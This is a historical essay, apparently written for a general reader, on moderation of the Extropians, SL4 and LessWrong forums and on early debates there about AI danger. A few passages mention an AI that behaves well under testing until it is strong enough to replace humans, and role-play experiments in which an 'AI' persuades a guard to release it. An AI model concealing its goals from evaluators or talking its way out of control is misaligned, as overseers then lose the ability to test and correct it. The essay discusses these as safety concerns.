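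But being calm about an idea is different from having good reasons to believe it. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, said he was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, but this did not mean he expected it to happen. He also pointed out that the people who think each step up the scale makes a person more correct are those high on it. If they use the scale to decide whom to listen to, they may mistake a well-informed sceptic for someone who has not yet got used to the idea.

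SL4's subscribers were discussing the dangers of technology within weeks. In March 2000 one of them posted a newspaper report about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy could not say how he would prevent it. Three weeks later Greg A, the chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied that he had an answer involving technology his company was developing, so SL4 evidently did not keep out every poor post.

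### Moderation on SL4

In February 2002 Yudkowsky told the Extropians about SL4's first live chat. He explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, where an author needs a reason to send a message, rather than a "free speech" list, where a moderator needs a reason to stop one. SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

The two lists were on good terms, and ExI let SL4 use its server for the chat. Yudkowsky did not yet know whether live conversation would need moderating. SL4's chat page later described the room as less formal than the mailing list and "sometimes newbie-friendly". It warned newcomers that a stranger who thought the singularity was a kind of fish might answer their questions.

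That April, during a discussion of politics on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote that the only way he knew to keep politics and pseudoscience off a mailing list was to moderate it. As an example, he quoted a notice from a list whose name he had replaced with asterisks, then admitted that he wasn't fooling anyone. When a discussion on SL4 seemed about to turn political, the moderator, almost certainly Yudkowsky, had immediately responded that political issues without "direct" futuristic content were not appropriate there.

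In the notice, the moderator labelled which statements were personal and which he made as moderator. Speaking personally, he said that politics does affect the singularity but that people's evolved instincts make them pay far too much attention to it. He wrote that politics, from the inside, is "a sport with teams". As moderator again, he told subscribers that they could have a favourite team but should not cheer for it on SL4.

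The labels showed which sentences were orders. But the personal opinion came with an order to stop, so a subscriber who thought politics deserved more attention could hardly reply without appearing to disobey. The notice was still far gentler than ExI's gun ban, since it contained no threat of removal, and it came before the argument had developed far.

Yudkowsky's example does not show that only moderation works. SL4's subscribers had joined to discuss the singularity, so they were probably already less inclined to argue about politics. Anyone who did want to argue about politics could use the Extropians list, and the moderator could truthfully say that more appropriate forums existed.

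Yudkowsky thought the Extropians list's openness brought in so many irrelevant messages that "the real posters" might eventually leave. He said he would be sad to lose the list, but that it was not the whole transhumanist movement. Losing it would also have made SL4's rules harder to defend, because its moderators would have had one less place to send people.

### Hibbard's case for regulating AI

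In May 2003 SL4's subscribers argued about whether governments should regulate AI, a political question with plenty of direct futuristic content. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had criticised the Singularity Institute's plans for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would reliably treat humans well. His first objection, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), was that the Institute ignored the political process. The Institute had predicted in one document that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky replied within a day, on both SL4 and another list about AI.

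By 26 May the discussion had split into many threads, and Hibbard brought them together in one long message. He began with Ben Goertzel's distinction between two possible futures. In a "hard takeoff", an AI improves itself so quickly that outsiders have no time to react. In a "soft takeoff", progress is gradual, leaving time for peer review and legislation. Goertzel expected something in between, which did not reassure him much.

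Hibbard expected a long soft takeoff. He thought intelligent machines were probably decades away, because researchers were making no real progress in connecting a program's words to experience. He wrote that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses until it linked the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. Even then, it would need years to learn good judgment.

He then considered three policies. He thought a ban on AI, which he attributed to Joy, was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits and some would build AI illegally. He also thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible, because the public would become frightened once machines became intelligent, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He called the third policy, regulation, the best of a bad set of alternatives.

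Hibbard answered nine objections. One was that rules would slow down law-abiding projects and let reckless ones win. He replied that having to hide their computers and staff would slow the reckless projects too. He added that the government might fund a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with resources no secret group could match. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate, which he called a disturbing problem. He hoped that democracies, being richer and increasingly cooperative, would develop AI first.

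Yudkowsky answered the same day with a challenge that he said no previous supporter of regulation had met. He asked Hibbard to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard replied that his argument rested on the danger of having no regulation, and that he did not claim to know everything about how to regulate. This reply is weak by itself, since a bad rule could be worse than none, but he did have a type of rule in mind. He wanted regulators to examine the values built into an AI and require it to value human happiness, which it would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language.

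Yudkowsky objected that an AI with those values could satisfy them by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. The AI would appear to work perfectly until it was strong enough to replace humans with them, so if he was right, a regulator who tested it beforehand would find nothing wrong. Hibbard began his answer with the idea that intelligence is essentially a model of the world used to predict long-term effects. But foresight alone does not solve the problem, because an AI that valued smiling faces would foresee that mannequins smile more reliably than people.

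Yudkowsky also argued that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand "how little it knows", and that voters' support gave politicians an illusion of infallibility. SL4's rules allowed this argument because it was about whom to trust with the singularity. It also sounded rather like libertarian partisanship, and Yudkowsky, who had founded the list, was defending his own employer. But he did not silence Hibbard, who was still answering him three weeks after the critique and kept copies of the exchange on his university web page.

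The Singularitarian list's rules would have stopped this discussion after three messages and required anyone who wanted to continue to wait a week and write a new article. The objection about mannequins, probably the most important in the exchange, came on the twentieth day, after Hibbard had explained what he wanted an AI to value.

### Loosemore's complaint

Richard Loosemore, another critic of the Singularity Institute, had a worse experience. His best-documented dispute with Yudkowsky was about psychology. Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In the standard example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist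 bank teller is a bank teller.

In a thread he started on 3 May with *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006), Loosemore argued that when the choice is between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", people in ordinary conversation would take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. He also suggested that the habits of mind behind such errors might be useful parts of a system that could not work by logic alone.

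Yudkowsky replied that experimenters had disproved the point about wording many times, and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore protested that he had not made that claim, and named several psychologists who he said agreed with him. On 25 August Yudkowsky answered that the protest only showed how little Loosemore knew about the field. He had looked up two of the researchers Loosemore mentioned, found no work by them in the field, and called Loosemore "rather ignorant". But he also accepted that mental shortcuts often give useful results, which is at least close to Loosemore's other suggestion.

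The next day Loosemore began reposting his old messages to the whole list. The archive includes part nine of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). Yudkowsky banned him soon afterwards.

Years later, Loosemore complained that when he tried to raise concerns about the Institute's approach to AI, he met a series of attacks that ended with a slanderous tirade from Yudkowsky and the ban. One of the Institute's defenders replied that Loosemore's messages had been dishonest, which Loosemore called another attack on his character.

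The ban may have been justified, since nine or more instalments of old messages would have tested any moderator's patience. But Yudkowsky was judging a man he had just been arguing with. Burch had also contributed to the gun threads he ruled on, but he at least consulted More before penalising anyone. Hibbard had attacked the same Institute on the same list and stayed, which suggests the ban was not part of a general policy of removing critics.

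Another long-time reader complained instead that SL4 had too little moderation and was badly repetitive. If so, the list's preference for advanced topics did not stop people from rehashing the basics.

### Critics who shared the premises

SL4's main advantage was that subscribers did not have to start every discussion by showing that superintelligence was worth talking about. They could ask what it would want and whether anyone could control it, and return to those questions over several years. One reader remembered the programmer Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky, and Justin Corwin's reports of experiments in which a person playing an AI tries to persuade a human guard to release it.

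*My Recollection*, by a former subscriber, says that an important topic was whether AI of human ability or better would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced the subscriber, though not everybody. The Singularitarian charter had left hardly any room for this question in 1999, because the answer affects whether anyone should hurry. Strict topic rules therefore did not always protect a list's purpose from doubt. Much depended on whether the founder considered a question advanced or basic.

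SL4 did lose critics who rejected its premises. Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky about law and about what an AI should value, but both men expected a singularity and thought a carelessly built AI could destroy humanity. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible or undesirable would have been debating the basics. Such people could still write to the Extropians, and according to SL4's chat page, its visitors overlapped considerably with those of ExI's chat room. But an objection raised on one list did not automatically reach the people arguing on the other.

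Hibbard believed that most SL4 members wanted no regulation of AI. He was in the minority and may have overestimated his opposition, but his impression is plausible for an offshoot of a libertarian list. People joined SL4 because they were interested in superintelligence, and they did not necessarily know anything about regulation. A subscriber with a career in writing safety rules for aircraft or drugs might have been able to draft the enforceable regulation that Yudkowsky asked for, or to explain why nobody could.

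A former subscriber remembers that his inability to do a basic probability calculation frustrated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The former subscriber writes that many subscribers were convinced AI would be dangerous, but gradually realised they did not know how to think well enough to help.

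## Moderation on LessWrong and what former subscribers concluded

In 2009, after ten years of arguing about moderation on mailing lists, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a website for essays and comments on how to think clearly. Much of the debate about the dangers of AI now takes place there. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), he told the site's first users that good online communities mostly die because they refuse to defend themselves.

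### The argument of 2009

The decline he described is gradual, and one more bad message never seems to justify expelling anybody. A fool joins a good discussion, and the members put up with him because he is only one person. If he is just articulate enough to need correcting, their corrections take over the conversation. Fewer able newcomers join. Then a second fool arrives, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives begin to leave.

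Yudkowsky had once attributed this reluctance to naivety, but he now blamed an instinct against letting any one person become chief. He also thought that academics found it easy to condemn censorship because high fees and the fear of bad grades already protected their own discussions. Anyone can join an online forum, so he argued that moderators who wait until they are certain act too late. He urged members to support their moderators, even when they were on opposite sides of a quarrel. Anyone who disliked a moderator could leave, as he had once done himself, and he wrote that a community with truly abusive moderators "is probably not worth saving".

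Apart from LessWrong, the only forums he names are Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, and 4chan, an image board known for its lack of restraint. He doesn't mention the Extropians list or SL4. He recalls a "rationalist hangout" that slowly decayed while he urged its moderators on and they doubted themselves. This resembles the Extropians list in June 1999, when he told Burch to expel people faster. The hangout is unlikely to be SL4, because he was in charge there. But he may have meant another forum, and the Extropians' successor list was still running in 2009.

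Yudkowsky therefore gave no case that a reader could check. Forums also empty for other reasons, such as the Extropians' subscription fee.

### Why voting was supposed to help

LessWrong readers could raise or lower a comment's score by a point, and the software hid comments that fell below a threshold, so moderation did not depend on one person's willingness to take charge. Yudkowsky knew that some readers would hesitate to vote a comment down for fear of groupthink. He told them to trust themselves, and guessed that a comment they wanted to vote down really was bad at least nine times out of ten.

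On LessWrong, a few negative votes hid a comment from everyone who had not chosen to see it, whereas a vote in Leitl's 1999 ranking matrix would have changed only what the voter received.

One user, thomblake, had already cast 2,538 negative votes, equal to about a fifth of all the posts and comments on the site, when a new rule limited each user's negative votes to their karma, the total score of their own contributions. The site's programmers soon raised the limit to four times karma, which still left thomblake about 500 votes over the limit. Another user pointed out that voting for thomblake's comments, whatever their quality, now gave thomblake more power to vote down other people's.

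The essay also worried people it was probably not aimed at. A newcomer called byrnema, who was sympathetic to religion, concluded that she might be the fool and offered to leave. Several members urged her to stay, but ciphergoth proposed that anyone who did not understand why the site ruled out belief in God was not ready to post there. Someone asked whether that would exclude Robert Aumann, a religious mathematician famous for his work on rational disagreement. "Um. No. Busted," ciphergoth replied, and later preferred an atheist community to an atheists-only one. Yudkowsky advised byrnema to treat consistent downvotes as a hint that people did not want the discussion.

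A negative vote may mean that an argument is bad, that readers have heard it too often, or that they dislike its conclusion, and the score alone doesn't show which. ExI's 1996 rule against "debating the basics" had raised the same problem.

### Objections to the essay

One reader wrote that a moderator has to avoid both "too much craziness and too much groupthink", and should be a neutral referee, not a leading contributor. Yudkowsky was LessWrong's leading contributor. Another reader had left a forum whose moderators kept expanding their definition of a troll until they banned a long-standing member who occasionally mentioned being transsexual.

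A defender of strict moderation asked for an example of a forum worth joining that would have improved by listening to its unpopular members. In 20 years online, this person had seen fools turn out to be the lonely voices of reason once, "maybe". Someone answered by alluding to the poker players' saying that if you can't spot the sucker at the table, you are the sucker. The reply is strong because members of a closed-minded forum will remember the dissenters they drove out as fools, so they can't judge from experience how often they were wrong. Yudkowsky's figure of nine times out of ten has the same weakness.

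In 2017 a reader wrote that the essay had turned out to be wrong. The reader argued that LessWrong had become less lively and more prone to groupthink, and that moderators and voters were both partly to blame. The reader's example was Loosemore, whom Yudkowsky had banned from SL4 and had now supposedly chased off LessWrong too. Others replied that Loosemore had mostly attacked positions nobody held, and that readers had voted Yudkowsky's rude comment about him down to -18. In that case, voting let ordinary members rebuke the founder in a way that SL4's subscribers could not.

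The most important objection came in late 2018 from someone who had cited the essay for nearly ten years while moderating forums. This moderator now thought the essay relied on the assumption that people expelled from one forum could find another. By then a few companies ran most online discussion, and a rival could lose its bandwidth or its means of taking payments. A respondent suggested making the big networks work with smaller ones, so that people would have many forums to choose from and strict moderation could coexist with free speech.

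### How LessWrong is moderated now

LessWrong declined during the 2010s, and a team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched it after users voted on whether to turn it into an archive. Votes still determine what readers see, but votes from highly rated users count for more. Since *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018), authors have also been able to moderate comments on their own posts, and those with enough karma can ban specific users from commenting there.

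LessWrong's staff can warn users, ban them or limit how often they post. In *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), one moderator proposed that new users should start with a limit of one comment a day and one post a week. The early Extropians list also had quotas, but these would serve as a probation for new users.

AI has created a further problem, because people can now post pages they have neither written nor read, whereas tedious posters on the Extropians list had to type their messages. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* shows authors how to put text written by a language model in a labelled, collapsible section. In *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* (2026), a moderator who was more worried than their colleagues argued that people who post something implicitly vouch that it is worth adding to the conversation.

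### The ban on Said Achmiz

In August 2025, Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's most persistent critics, for three years and explained the decision in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Achmiz typically asked an author for a definition or an example, and said so if the answer did not satisfy him. He had also built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site, and Habryka wrote that such work had earned him extra patience. In almost every one of the previous seven years, Habryka had spent around 100 hours trying to change how Achmiz commented.

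The moderators had tried milder measures. After Achmiz quarreled with another prominent user, Duncan Sabien, they suspended both until the two reached an agreement with the staff (*Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, 2023). They then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Four of the arguments about his conduct had each been between 32,000 and 64,000 words long.

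Habryka feared two kinds of decline. In one, which he named after LinkedIn, people only praise each other. In the other, they sneer at everything without saying clearly what is wrong. He accepted that Achmiz protected the site from the first but thought Achmiz pushed it towards the second.

Habryka's main argument was that answering a critical comment properly takes much longer than writing it, by his guess about five times as long. A critic who spends an hour writing six questions, ten minutes on each, can leave authors with five hours of work. An author who stops replying seems to have no answer, as on the Extropians list, while the critic can stop at any time. Habryka added that Achmiz himself had written that people should interpret an author who ignored simple requests for clarification as ignorant.

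Habryka thought votes did not solve this because most people stopped reading. He was not certain and had not examined the voting records, but he believed that about three replies down, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. The author could then mistake their votes for the opinion of the whole site. If he was right, voting fails in the long, tiring exchanges where Yudkowsky most needed it to work.

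Habryka justified a severe penalty with a rule from the economics of crime. If an offence brings a gain *g* and the offender is caught with probability *p*, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is greater than *g*/*p*. If the gain is 10 and moderators catch one offence in five, the penalty must be above 50. He thought hostility disguised as innocent questions was especially hard to catch. But the difficulty is that it looks like honest curiosity, so moderators will sometimes punish people who are simply curious, and a harsher penalty makes those mistakes worse.

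Habryka considered appointing a court of independent judges but decided against it. He thought that good judges would be expensive, that panel members seldom care enough about the result, and that formal procedure often serves mainly to protect the people deciding. May, who had found the Extropians' private court absurd, would probably have agreed with the decision. Habryka preferred to take personal responsibility. He promised to wait a few days before banning any established member, to encourage colleagues who disagreed to publish their views, and nearly always to let the accused reply. Anyone still dissatisfied could leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation Habryka heads, to replace him.

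### The case against the ban

Achmiz replied that he had not failed to learn anything, and that he and the moderators simply disagreed about how to run a forum. He also pointed out that it was usually the moderators who started the enormous threads about him and kept them going.

Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone who wastes a mathematics seminar's time with easily answered questions. Achmiz invited readers to look up all his requests for examples and count how many authors had answered easily. He expected few, which would suggest that the requests had exposed real gaps. He gave no figure, and a low one would be ambiguous, because authors who found him tiresome might have had examples but not bothered to reply. As alternatives to a ban, he suggested letting users ignore each other, creating separate sections with different standards of rigour, or adopting explicit rules against certain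 kinds of comment.

A friend of his who had written more than 100 posts for the site made a longer case in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). The friend argued that a forum can force people to make sound arguments only if commenters point out the flaws. An honest author should welcome a question that exposes a flaw and can ignore a stupid one, so the friend didn't think it mattered that asking is easier than answering. The friend also noted that Achmiz wrote in 2023 that people should feel free to downvote and ignore any comment they thought unproductive.

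The friend also challenged Habryka's claim that dissatisfied users could go elsewhere. In 2017 Habryka had endorsed a call to rebuild LessWrong as the one place where a scattered community could hold a "single conversation". The more he succeeded, the harder it would be for an expelled member to find the same conversation anywhere else. This is the 2018 objection applied to a much smaller forum.

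The two sides also disputed how many authors Achmiz had put off. In an earlier argument, Habryka had named the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among them. Alexander told the friend that he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz, though he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had around 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his bad impression turned positive once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose. But Sabien had kept at least one essay off the site because of Achmiz, and another prolific author thought it would be good if Achmiz left. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints.

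LessWrong therefore lost at least one essay because of Achmiz, and he annoyed several of its writers, but the claim that many leading authors stayed away because of him is poorly supported. His benefits are harder to count, because nobody sees the mistakes that authors avoid by expecting his questions. As an example of a benefit, the friend described how Achmiz objected to a clever analogy through several rounds of email until the friend removed it, which made the post clearer.

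But the friend had asked for that criticism. Persistent criticism can help an author who wants it and exhaust one who doesn't, which is a good argument for letting each author decide whether to allow it. Eight users had already banned Achmiz from their posts. Habryka objected that Achmiz then criticised authors elsewhere on the site for using that power, so they still faced consequences for it. The friend answered that Achmiz had mostly been finishing interrupted discussions or replying to remarks about himself. The friend has the better case here, because authors' power to close comments on their own posts should not let them stop people discussing how they use it.

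### How others remember the Extropians list

In November 2025 a former administrator of the Extropians list published *The Future Is Extropian*, which gives a much warmer account of open argument and attributes the list's success to "generative disagreement". According to a summary of the essay, subscribers criticised each other directly but in good faith, speculated with some discipline, respected clarity more than credentials, and were willing to change their minds. The author says he was administrator in 1996, so he was almost certainly McFadzean.

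Some exchanges fit this description well, such as the one in which Moravec conceded much of his case to Hanson, but the gun threads do not. The essay traces Bitcoin, AI research and the study of existential risk back to the list through people who became well known, which leaves out anyone who gave up and unsubscribed. Its author also presents his own philosophy as a continuation of the Extropians', so he has a stake in their reputation. Some of the same people also argued on the Cypherpunks list, which had hardly any rules, so their later achievements can't show which list's habits were better. The summary ends with open questions, including why these norms did not last in the communities that followed.

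Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) also describes the list fondly, calling it "legendary". It reports that More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had recently met online to debate the future of AI.

In *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a member of the successor list said that subscribers used to treat self-improving AI as hypothetical, but now they can argue about examples that at least technically qualify. The member added that politics had also come back, this time as a risk to some of the futures they discuss.

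## Which ideas about AI and dangerous technology got a hearing

Getting a hearing on the Extropians list can mean that people were free to post an idea, that others answered it carefully, or that it still had influence years later. ExI's written rules mostly affected who could post. Whether an idea got careful answers depended more on subscribers' habits and on whether the person who raised it was there to defend it.

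In December 1998 Bostrom argued on the list that a superhuman AI might not treat people well. In March 2000 subscribers read an essay in which Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems urged researchers to give up some technologies.

### Bostrom's warning about superintelligence

AI danger had already come up in 1993, when Hanson put "insolent AI" on his list of coming problems. The 1998 exchange grew out of a disagreement between Yudkowsky and a subscriber named Paul Hughes. Hughes said he would choose his own survival over logic every time, and asked why a slower path to the singularity was not feasible.

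Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 2 December that as technology improves, it takes fewer resources either to bring about the singularity or to destroy the world. Eventually, he argued, a single person with nanotechnology could do either. A small group might try to keep the technology to itself, but it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Delay would therefore only add to the danger. His goal was for a higher intelligence to exist, and after that, he wrote, "I've handed over the responsibility."

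Two days later Yudkowsky told Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself but would accept a superintelligence's judgment even if he knew it would mean everyone's death. He gave a 98 per cent probability that the singularity was a good thing and a 40 per cent probability that human awareness was.

Yudkowsky argued from the premise that nobody knows what is objectively moral. Bostrom disagreed, saying that everyone on the list knew, for instance, that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that if it is also good for people now alive to survive the singularity, it would be right to postpone it by a year whenever the delay would greatly improve their chances. Yudkowsky replied three hours later that if saving people was the moral thing to do, a superintelligence would work this out and do it.

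Bostrom then distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop being possible above some level of intelligence. He wanted the builders of a superintelligence to give it a strong drive to follow a morality in which human survival mattered greatly.

On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) criticised this proposal. He asked what would happen if the builders chose the wrong values, and challenged Bostrom to define "human". An AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. Errors in the original rules might build up instead of cancelling out. He gave such controls a 1 per cent chance of leading to paradise where the alternative was extermination. People might also enhance their own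 minds, and controlling them as well would cut the odds to one in 10,000. He thought the builders should program an AI to seek correct answers rather than a particular set of answers.

This is a serious objection to Bostrom's remedy, but it doesn't answer his warning, because an AI that found the correct answers might still not act on them. Yudkowsky had already admitted that superintelligences unbound by morality would be "a REAL problem" and that he saw no way of finding out except by trying.

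Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that builders could add safeguards, such as a clause letting humans and their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom wanted to climb into the driver's seat before it picked up speed. He added that the universe has enough resources to spare some for people who refuse to upload, so it would take little to protect them in case human life has great moral value. This argument is strong against someone who had just put the value of human awareness at 40 per cent. The voting clause is weaker, since a superintelligence might be able to talk the voters into anything.

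Bostrom suggested that they agree to disagree about whether it was moral to make sure AIs were kind to humans. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence. No later message in the exchange has turned up. The exchange included at least 14 messages to the list from Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hughes and Finney, counting those that survive only as quotations. Yudkowsky wrote about half of them.

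Bostrom was free to post his warning, and Yudkowsky answered within hours, at length and mostly on the point. In it Bostrom separated intelligence from goals, an idea he later named the orthogonality thesis, which became a standard part of the case that AI is dangerous. By 2003 Yudkowsky was defending plans for Friendly AI, a position much closer to Bostrom's in 1998 than to his own that year. This doesn't prove that Bostrom persuaded him, because several years had passed and discussions on another mailing list could also have changed his mind.

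### Yudkowsky and den Otter

In March 2000 Yudkowsky asked a subscriber named D. den Otter to resume a debate they had dropped some months earlier for no particular reason. They had been trading messages of about 30 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, each. Den Otter guessed that they had reached a stalemate but agreed to continue.

On 13 March Yudkowsky listed the points on which he and den Otter agreed, including that an AI's motives were "a coinflip", so that AIs might be nice or might wipe everyone out. They also agreed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. They disagreed about how a selfish person should try to survive. Den Otter wanted to upload himself before anybody built such a mind. Yudkowsky thought den Otter would do better to help design a "Sysop Mind", an AI that would look after everyone, much as a system operator looks after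 a computer network.

Yudkowsky said he wanted complete agreement on the correct course of action, not the usual argument with many sides, because he thought the question was one of perception rather than choice. He did not get that agreement. Den Otter asked how he had arrived at figures of roughly 30 per cent and 0.1 per cent, apparently the chances of surviving by the two routes. Xiaoguang Li, who had been following the debate, found the logic of both sides nearly flawless but thought their premises rested on what felt right to each of them.

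The last known message is from 18 March, when Yudkowsky was still arguing that the right action was the same for selfish and unselfish people. At least four people took part, in about a dozen messages. They said little about the danger itself because the two main debaters already accepted it.

Den Otter had written that somebody should curb AI research, and Dan Fabulich pressed him on what he meant. Den Otter said he did not want the state to do it, since "outlawing never stopped anything". He suggested that concerned private individuals approach the leading AI scientists and their funders and explain that the research might wipe out the human species.

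### The response to Bill Joy

On the day Yudkowsky listed those points of agreement, other subscribers were starting to discuss Joy's essay, the cover story of Wired magazine's April issue. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that his unease about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) quoted his complaint that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

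M. E. Smith, the warmest advocate of Joy's essay, did not subscribe to the list because he preferred to skim the archives for the useful posts. In *The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he wrote that Joy was alarmed mainly because small groups or even individuals might one day be able to use the new technologies, though nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had already been a danger for decades. Smith expected many subscribers to disagree with Joy, but an overwhelming majority of humanity to agree with Joy.

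One subscriber answered Smith within hours, before reading the essay. He distinguished the end of humanity as we know it from the end of all minds resembling ours. He wrote that Extropians would oppose a world overrun by self-copying machines, but that they accepted that people might become nonbiological, and that some, like Moravec, would not mind if robots replaced people entirely. He replied carefully, but he also suggested that the wish to prevent this replacement was "mindless genetic programming talking".

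The main thread began that night when Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called Joy's essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it a little sad that someone at the heart of Silicon Valley had written it. At least eight replies followed within 17 hours. Lorrey wrote only that Joy must be in his dotage.

Finney wrote the fullest reply, 80 minutes after Clark. He thought Joy had described the dangers only sketchily and ignored the harm his remedy would do. Finney argued that giving up whole technologies would require universal monitoring, which is dangerous in itself, and that stopping economic growth would mean suffering and death for poor people around the world. He also objected that Joy had considered how bad the outcome could be but not how likely it was. Finney had believed the warnings that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and he now thought the chance of a catastrophe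 had been close to zero.

Finney was right that a person who wants to halt economic growth should consider what people would lose. His example is weaker, because companies and governments had spent years repairing their computers before 2000, so the quiet New Year is little evidence of what would have happened if they had ignored the warnings.

Joy feared that robots would out-compete people, and Finney answered with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a robot can make 100 tools or 50 meals, and a person can make one tool or one meal. The robot is better at both, but it gives up two tools for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells meals to the robot for one and a half tools each, both gain. The principle shows that people would still have something to sell, but not that they would earn enough to live on or that the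 robots would trade with them instead of taking what they wanted.

Hanson called Joy's essay a sermon rather than an academic argument. He singled out Joy's fear that people who moved into machines would no longer be human, and thought the same intuition lay behind most fears of the future. He compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disapproves of how his grandchildren live and forgets that his own ancestors would have disapproved of him. This is a good answer to objections to gradual, voluntary change, but it doesn't answer fears of an engineered plague, which would be neither gradual nor voluntary.

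Finney came closest to addressing Smith's point about the danger from small groups and individuals. He wrote that it would be hard to design a runaway replicator that comparable technology could not defeat, but he did not consider whether the defenders would have that technology ready in time. In December 1998, Yudkowsky had used almost the same premise as Joy, writing that one person with nanotechnology could destroy the world, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that people should hurry. In February 2001 he wrote that the threats Joy described were all "more or less real" and that only Joy's remedies were unworkable.

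The most favourable reply in the thread came from Ken Clements, who welcomed the debate but did not support Joy's side of it. He found the essay well written and expected it to be a watershed because it told the public that these technologies were coming. But he also wrote that species, including *Homo sapiens*, naturally come and go, and that it was too late to turn back.

Joy had expressed sympathy for some ideas of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Finney returned to this in a second message, arguing that Joy's plan would condemn billions to poverty and that Kaczynski was "a piker" compared with Joy. Hanson had asked in passing why anyone should be shocked to agree with Kaczynski about something, since an evil man need not be wrong about everything. People began discussing this question instead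 of Joy's. Yudkowsky's message of 21 March was about how people judge those who agree with a bad man, as was the last known message, on 7 April. By then at least nine people had replied to Clark, in at least 12 messages.

More had not read the essay when the thread began. He belonged to a private email list where Joy and others were discussing it, and he offered to pass on subscribers' questions and criticisms. His considered answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), came out on 7 May. He began by saying that scientists expect a colleague to study earlier work before publishing, and complained that Joy had made a "public show of ignorance". Extropy Institute published the essay alongside responses from Kurzweil and Vita-More. Vita-More had already called Joy "kill-Joy" in *Imagination Redux* (2000), which she sent to the list, though she allowed that there is nothing wrong with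 apprehension, because it warns people.

Wired printed the views of 85 readers in its July issue. The subscriber who posted *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here", and was disappointed that most were favourable. Kurzweil wrote in his letter that abandoning broad areas of technology would only drive them underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise, but that giving up narrower ones could buy time to develop defences. Vinge called this a nice way to think about the problem and added that it was probably bad to give up a technology if enforcing the ban required keeping it. The subscriber quoted both men fairly, then predicted that Greenpeace and the Moral Majority would soon have lists of things for everyone to give up.

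Joy's argument therefore reached the list without obstruction, and at least two people answered parts of it well. But subscribers never discussed at length the most promising question it raised, which was whether anyone could safely give up a narrower set of technologies.

### The edited exchange on Vinge's singularity

In 1998 Hanson had tried to organise a better discussion of the singularity, a term Vinge made popular and an idea he had set out in a 1993 essay. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on any point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, including Minsky, Drexler, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson.

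Thirteen people accepted the invitation. According to Hanson's *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), each could write up to 1,500 words. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list. People therefore had time to think before they wrote, and Vinge, unlike Joy, was there to reply.

Some of the messages were very good. Finney (1998), for example, examined the analogy that humans could no more understand superhuman minds than insects can understand people. He pointed out that insects do quite well at predicting the few things about humans that matter to them. A butterfly avoids anything large that moves towards it, which helps it escape children with nets. Similarly, people might correctly predict some of a superior mind's behaviour without understanding its thoughts.

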